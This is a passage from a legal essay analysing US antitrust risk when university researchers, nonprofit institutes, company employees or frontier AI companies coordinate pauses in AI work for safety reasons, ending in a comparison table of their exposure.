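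Free models are harder to classify. An institute that publishes a model for anyone to download resembles a scientist who publishes a paper, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling in the Humane Society case suggests that gifts may fall outside the act. But a free model can compete with a paid one, and a start-up that builds on free models might have to buy access from a frontier AI company if the institutes stopped releasing them.

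The start-up could cite the 1998 *Virginia Vermiculite* decision, in which the court treated a gift of land as commercial partly because it reduced the supply of a mineral. The institutes could answer that W.R. Grace was a mining company with a competitor to exclude, while they sell nothing and have no commercial rival. The institutes have the better argument if they acted for safety and without a commercial partner. Their position would be much weaker if a frontier AI company had asked them to stop, or had funded them on condition that they did, because that company would gain from the loss of a free alternative.

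Like the moving companies discussed in *Alston*, small institutes would have another defense if their models made up only a small part of the supply. The FTC would probably lack authority over them if they are genuine charities.

The institutes can avoid most of these problems if each sets its own release policy. They could publish their criteria and share evidence about how people misuse models, as long as they did not promise one another to apply the same criteria.

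### Employees who jointly refuse certain work

Suppose research engineers at three competing AI companies announce that they will not work on automated AI development until their employers accept outside safety testing. They are agreeing to withhold valuable work, and their refusal might delay several products at once. But the labor exemption gives them a good defense, because workers may act together across companies in a dispute over their work. A similar agreement among their chief executives would be much riskier legally.

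The defense works only if the engineers have a real dispute with their employers. The September statements make that harder to show. If a chief executive has publicly endorsed a slowdown, a plaintiff could argue that the staff are carrying out management's plan. The engineers' demand for outside testing helps them if the companies have resisted it. They would lose the exemption if they made the halt part of an agreement among their employers.

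Seniority also matters, because courts generally attribute to a company what its representatives do within their authority. A research director who refuses to run an experiment is withholding personal labor, but one who tells a counterpart at a rival company, "We will hold off if you do," may be making an agreement for both companies. It would make little difference that both are scientists or that they discussed it at an academic conference.

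Scientists can therefore face more antitrust risk in agreeing to a moratorium when they speak for a company that sells models than they did at a university. In 1974, Paul Berg could promise to stop his own experiments without taking a product away from anyone. The same promise today from an AI company's head of research may affect what millions of subscribers receive for their money. Employees who sign an open letter would be wise to state that they speak for themselves, to make no promises about their companies' plans, and to keep internal release schedules out of the discussion.

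AI companies often give employees shares, so a plaintiff might also argue that the engineers stood to gain as owners if competition weakened. *Hutcheson* protects workers who act in their own interest, but it concerned their interest as workers. Even if the exemption applies, it is a defense only to antitrust claims, so the engineers might still lose their jobs or face breach-of-contract claims.

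### Frontier AI companies that agree to stop training

Companies that agree to stop training have the weakest position, even if they argue that training is research and that an unfinished model is not yet a product. They train models in order to sell access to them, and a delay in training can delay the next product. The Justice Department took a similar view of carmakers that allegedly agreed to hold back exhaust-control devices.

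The companies could also argue that they would keep selling their current models, perhaps with better service because the computers used for training could serve customers instead. That would help them dispute the size of the harm, but it would not rebut the subscribers' complaint that competition should have given them a better model.

Felstead analyzes a more detailed plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which the trigger is a failed safety test:

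1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers hear about the result.
3. The other developers pause work on similar models.
4. The companies investigate the danger and reduce it, and they resume once the models meet set safety thresholds.

The antitrust risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, Felstead sees little risk because there is no agreement. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the plan is easier to defend than a direct pact. But one company's failed test would stop another company's work, so a court might find an agreement among the companies despite the separate contracts. A plaintiff could cite *Interstate Circuit* to support that argument,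 since every company would know that the plan depended on the others joining.

A formal pact among the companies carries the greatest risk. Felstead warns that a court could condemn it per se as an output restriction, without hearing the safety justification. He quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* that courts ordinarily condemn output limits between competitors as illegal per se. But the Court gave the NCAA's limits on televised football a fuller review, because teams must agree on some things for college football to exist. That reasoning is hard to apply to AI companies, since each can train and sell a model without its rivals' cooperation.

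Public invitations are risky too. In an essay that Felstead discusses, the Anthropic Institute wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. This statement resembles, in form, the FTC's example of a public offer to end a price war. Anthropic can reply that it was proposing a public policy and had safety reasons for the condition. The essay gives one such reason, which is that less careful companies could overtake the most careful one if it stopped alone.

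Other lawyers think existing law leaves companies more freedom than the debate over a waiver suggests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues that several existing routes allow collective safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competitors who agree to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, many wanted guidance from the agencies, and several considered the rule of reason adequate for genuine safety cooperation.

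The panel's reasons varied. One expert thought that a standard-setting organization could deal with safety under current law, though *Allied Tube* shows that private standards can also create liability. Another recommended prompt business review letters, but warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. A third objected to weighing safety against lost competition, because the engineers' case arguably forbids it and because officials could then add any other social goal they liked. That expert preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can change guidance more easily than Congress can change a statute.

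These views are closer to Felstead's than they seem, since he also thinks that many safety collaborations would survive antitrust review and opposes a general exemption. Companies can probably share safety research, report incidents and test models together if they leave prices, customers and release plans out of these collaborations. A promise to stop training is different because the companies are agreeing to the halt itself. The experts who trust the rule of reason do not show that a court would apply it to such a promise, and the companies would have to fund years of litigation to find out.

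### Why a public mission does not protect a company that sells subscriptions

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as the shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Both companies charge subscribers for a service, and neither fact makes those sales less commercial. The Third Circuit held that MIT's tuition and student aid were commercial even though MIT had no shareholders. Public benefit status also does not take a company outside the FTC's authority, because the company still does business for profit.

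Having a nonprofit parent gives an AI company only limited protection under Section 1. Courts generally treat a parent and a subsidiary it fully owns as one party, so the parent can order the subsidiary to stop training without creating an agreement under Section 1. If the parent instead promises a rival company that the subsidiary will stop, the promise involves two separate parties and a product on sale. Under the 1998 *Virginia Vermiculite* decision, the parent could not defend that promise as charity.

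A mission can even lead a company to make an agreement with a competitor. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead reasons that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to consent to OpenAI's help. The charter refers to "case-by-case agreements", and if OpenAI signed one, a plaintiff could call it an agreement to restrict output. OpenAI may never sign one, since the charter does not define which projects qualify.

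Public benefit status is more useful to a company that pauses alone, because its directors can more easily defend giving up revenue for safety if shareholders object. If several companies slow down at the same time, a public mission also gives each of them an independent reason to do so. But that reason only helps show that they had no agreement, so it helps little once executives have promised one another to slow down.

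### The four pauses compared

The table assumes that all the participants sincerely believe the work is dangerous.

| Question | University researchers | Nonprofit institutes | Company employees | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops? | One class of experiments | Release or licensing of one type of model | The employees' own work on certain projects | Training of more capable models |
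| Is there an agreement? | Yes, if they promise one another to stop | Yes, if they set release policy together | Yes, among the employees | Yes for a pact; no if each company decides alone |
| Does a protection apply? | Only for requests to government; the political boycott defense is untested | Only for requests to government | Probably the labor exemption, if they have a real dispute and employers stay out of the agreement | Only for requests to government |
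| Does it restrain trade or commerce? | Probably not, except for contract research | Yes for paid licenses; uncertain for free models | Possibly, but the labor exemption would still protect them | Yes |
| Can they justify it? | They may not need to, because harm to competition is hard to show | Easier if they have a small share of the market; the per se rule is a risk if they sell licenses | They need no justification if the exemption applies | Difficult; a court might apply the per se rule and refuse to hear the safety argument |
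| Who could sue? | The Justice Department; few private plaintiffs | The Justice Department, states, would-be licensees and perhaps users of free models | Customers or enforcers, if the exemption fails | Subscribers, business customers, states and both federal agencies |
| Overall exposure | Low | Fairly low for free models; high for paid licenses | Low while the dispute is genuine | High |
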